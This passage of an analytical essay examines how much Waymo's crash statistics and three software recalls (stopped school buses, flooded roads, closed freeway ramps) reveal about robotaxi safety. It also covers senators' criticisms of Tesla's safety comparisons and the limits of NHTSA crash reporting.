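Waymo's 271.3 million miles are close to the first figure, but that figure assumes no deaths. Tucson.com's *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell and died after another car hit him. The Waymo car may have done nothing wrong, but the death still counts because human death rates also include crashes that a driver could not have prevented. The required distance rises to about 435 million miles with one death and about 580 million with two.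 Waymo says that it does not yet have enough miles to test its effect on deaths. Testing its effect on less severe outcomes takes far fewer miles, so the injury results are much more certain.

The calculation also assumes that every mile tests the same system under the same conditions, but Waymo changes its software regularly. The version at fault in the school-bus recall ran for about 11 weeks, from 20 August 2025 until its replacement on 5 November. At the 2 million miles a week that NHTSA reported, the fleet would have driven about 22 million miles in that time. Even with no deaths, that distance could only rule out a death rate above 13.6 per 100 million miles, about 12 times the human rate.

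Waymo defends pooling miles from different software versions by arguing that safety researchers routinely combine versions of a technology and that recent software accounts for most of the distance. Pooling is reasonable for estimating the whole fleet's past effect, but the result is weaker evidence about next month's release or a new city. The five areas in the comparison get little or no snow, so driving more miles there would not test how the vehicles handle it.

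### Stopped school buses

Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 after a television station showed a Waymo car driving around one in Atlanta. According to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025), the Austin school district had documented 19 such cases, including one in which a student was still in the road. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) reported six more in Atlanta. Neither city's school district reported an injury.

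Waymo filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles in December. The filing, quoted in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*, attributes the fault to software that Waymo had designed not to hold up priority vehicles such as public buses and school buses. A car could yield to a stopped school bus, then drive on to get out of its way.

On this account, the car perceived the bus but chose the wrong action. The software applied a rule for letting a bus proceed when the bus was keeping traffic stopped, so more labelled pictures of school buses would not have fixed the error. The start of the school year would also have brought more of these encounters, which could have exposed the flaw without causing it. The filing may not explain every case, because Atlanta's count began in May, before the August software release named in the recall.

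Waymo finished updating the cars on 17 November 2025. In KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025), its safety chief said the cars now performed better than human drivers around school buses. But CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software* reported that Austin had issued another citation after the update.

On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall fixed the defect. RTTNews' *NHTSA Opens Probe Into Effectiveness Of Waymo School Bus Recall* (2026) reported that it covers the 2,895 vehicles that received the update. Most of the incidents NHTSA has identified happened after the update, but that period was much longer and the fleet drove more, so this does not show that the update made the cars worse.

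Waymo told Reuters that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026 (*US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026). Citations are an incomplete measure because someone has to record and pursue each violation, and because schools close for the summer. A count of how often the cars met a stopped school bus, and how often they passed it, would test both claims. The record shows that the cars still passed stopped school buses after the update, but without that count we can't tell how much the update reduced the problem.

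### Flooded roads

Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles on 30 April 2026 after one drove onto a flooded road in San Antonio. According to NHTSA's description of the defect, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars*, a car on a faster road might slow down but still drive into standing water.

The slowing suggests that the software had detected something about the water, but does not show whether it had recognised a flood. The perception models may have correctly identified deep water, and the planner may still have judged it passable. Or the models may have registered only a wet or unusual surface, for which slowing down and continuing is often right. A shallow puddle can look much like a metre of water, so the images may not have shown the depth. NHTSA's description suggests that the car failed to act on what it detected, but does not rule out that it failed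 to perceive the depth.

Two months earlier, Waymo had presented a world model that could generate a flooded cul-de-sac. Waymo has not disclosed whether it trained or tested the affected software on generated floods, so the recall does not show that training on generated scenes failed.

Waymo responded by tightening its restrictions on driving in bad weather and sending an interim update to every affected car. NHTSA reported that a full remedy was still in development. Restricting where and when the cars drive reduces their exposure to floods but does not train the software to handle them. The restrictions also depend on recognising dangerous weather in time.

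### Closed freeway ramps and construction zones

In June 2026, Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles after incidents in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area that April and May. CBS News reported in *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* that the cars had driven past ramp-closure signs and into freeway construction zones, and that the software had repeatedly failed to recognise the closures.

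Of the three recalls, this one comes closest to a failure of perception, but "recognise" can cover two different errors. A car may fail to detect a sign or a row of cones, or it may detect each one without working out that together they mean the ramp is closed. Better object detection would help with the first error but not necessarily the second.

Closures are difficult because a few temporary objects can reverse the correct decision, even though the lanes, barriers and map may be the same as the day before. Waymo had also driven comparatively little on freeways, and it paused its freeway service while it worked on the problem.

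Crash statistics would not have revealed this defect. Waymo's comparison with human drivers leaves out freeways, and Tucson.com found no Waymo incidents connected with freeway construction in the federal crash data for Phoenix. Crash statistics also leave out cases where a car passes a school bus without hitting anyone. A fleet can therefore have a low crash rate and still have a dangerous defect, particularly when the situation that exposes the defect is uncommon or other people get out of the way.

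### Criticism of Tesla's safety statistics

Tesla also publishes comparisons with human drivers, but they concern Full Self-Driving under a driver's supervision. Its executives have described the software as ten times safer than a human driver, and Elon Musk has displayed a chart claiming 85% fewer crashes. In June 2026, Senator Markey's office (2026) released a letter to NHTSA from Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal. Drawing largely on a Reuters investigation, it makes four main criticisms:

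- Tesla counted its own crashes in which an airbag deployed, but compared them with US crashes in which a vehicle needed towing, a broader category.
- It compared its cars with the whole US fleet, which is much older.
- It attributed a crash to the software only if the software was on within five seconds of impact, whereas federal reporting uses 30 seconds.
- It relied on data that cars send automatically, which may never arrive if a crash destroys the transmitter.

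The mismatch between airbags and towing could matter a great deal. If airbags deployed in half of all tow-away crashes, a system exactly as safe as the average driver would appear to have 50% fewer crashes. The age of the cars probably matters less. The Swiss Re figures imply that the newest cars had roughly 14% fewer property-damage claims and 20% fewer injury claims than the average car, far too little to explain an 85% reduction.

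Tesla's five-second limit can exclude crashes that began with a software error. If the software steers towards a barrier and the driver takes control six seconds before impact, Tesla counts the crash as manual driving. The senators' letter shows that Tesla's figures are unreliable, but it does not estimate how many crashes the limit excludes. Even a perfect count would measure the software and an attentive driver together, not the software alone.

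The letter also cites former Tesla data labellers who described clips of cars hitting a concrete wall and nearly striking children. Their accounts show that such events happened but not how often they happened, especially if Tesla sent the labellers clips because something had gone wrong.

### What US crash reporting leaves out

Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to report crashes that involve automated driving. NHTSA describes the order as an early warning of defects, not a way to compare companies. Because the order does not require companies to report how many cars they operate or how far those cars drive, a company with ten reported crashes could be safer or more dangerous than one with a hundred.

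The order also focuses on crashes, so near misses, traffic violations and cars that block an ambulance can go unreported. These events are much more common than serious crashes and could give earlier warning. The senators add that Tesla is the only company that regularly withholds details of its crashes as confidential business information.

Crash reports are difficult to compare, even between driverless fleets. Waymo enters "none" as the driver of a driverless car, whereas Cruise entered a remote operator. Jang found that selecting only the crashes from 2021 to 2024 marked "none" would yield 455 Waymo incidents and one from another company.

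Towing is an equally poor guide to severity. In Jang's full collection, only the automated car needed towing in 791 crashes, while the other party's vehicle did in 159. Damage alone is unlikely to explain the difference, because the automated car was usually stationary when the other vehicle hit it. Operators tow a car that cannot resume driving itself, even if only a sensor has broken.

In June 2025, NHTSA stopped requiring reports of many trivial contacts, so a drop in reported crashes after that date may reflect the new threshold rather than better driving. Teoh and colleagues conclude that reading each crash description by hand cannot keep up as fleets grow.

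### From a failure to its cause

Waymo's crash record is fairly strong evidence that its cars have had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the cities and on the streets studied. The record provides almost no evidence about the separate effects of self-supervised pretraining, pseudo-labels or learned simulation, because it reflects their combined effect with lidar, radar, maps, remote assistance and limits on where the cars drive. No otherwise identical fleet has driven without one of those three methods.

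The recall filings include more about causes, but they describe how the vehicles behaved, not how the software was trained. Even the school-bus filing, the most detailed of the three, does not specify whether engineers wrote the rule about priority vehicles or the planner learned it from examples. A wrong rule and a wrong reward in a simulator could produce the same behaviour on the road.

Waymo could test some training methods on the road by running two versions of its software at the same time. In the four cities other than Atlanta, its fleet drove about 3.5 million miles a week in the first half of 2026. If a training method halved the rate of injury crashes, Waymo would have to drive about 69 million miles with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, which would take the fleet nine months. To have the same chance of detecting a 10% reduction, it would have to drive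 more than 2 billion miles with each version, and it would have replaced both versions many times by then.
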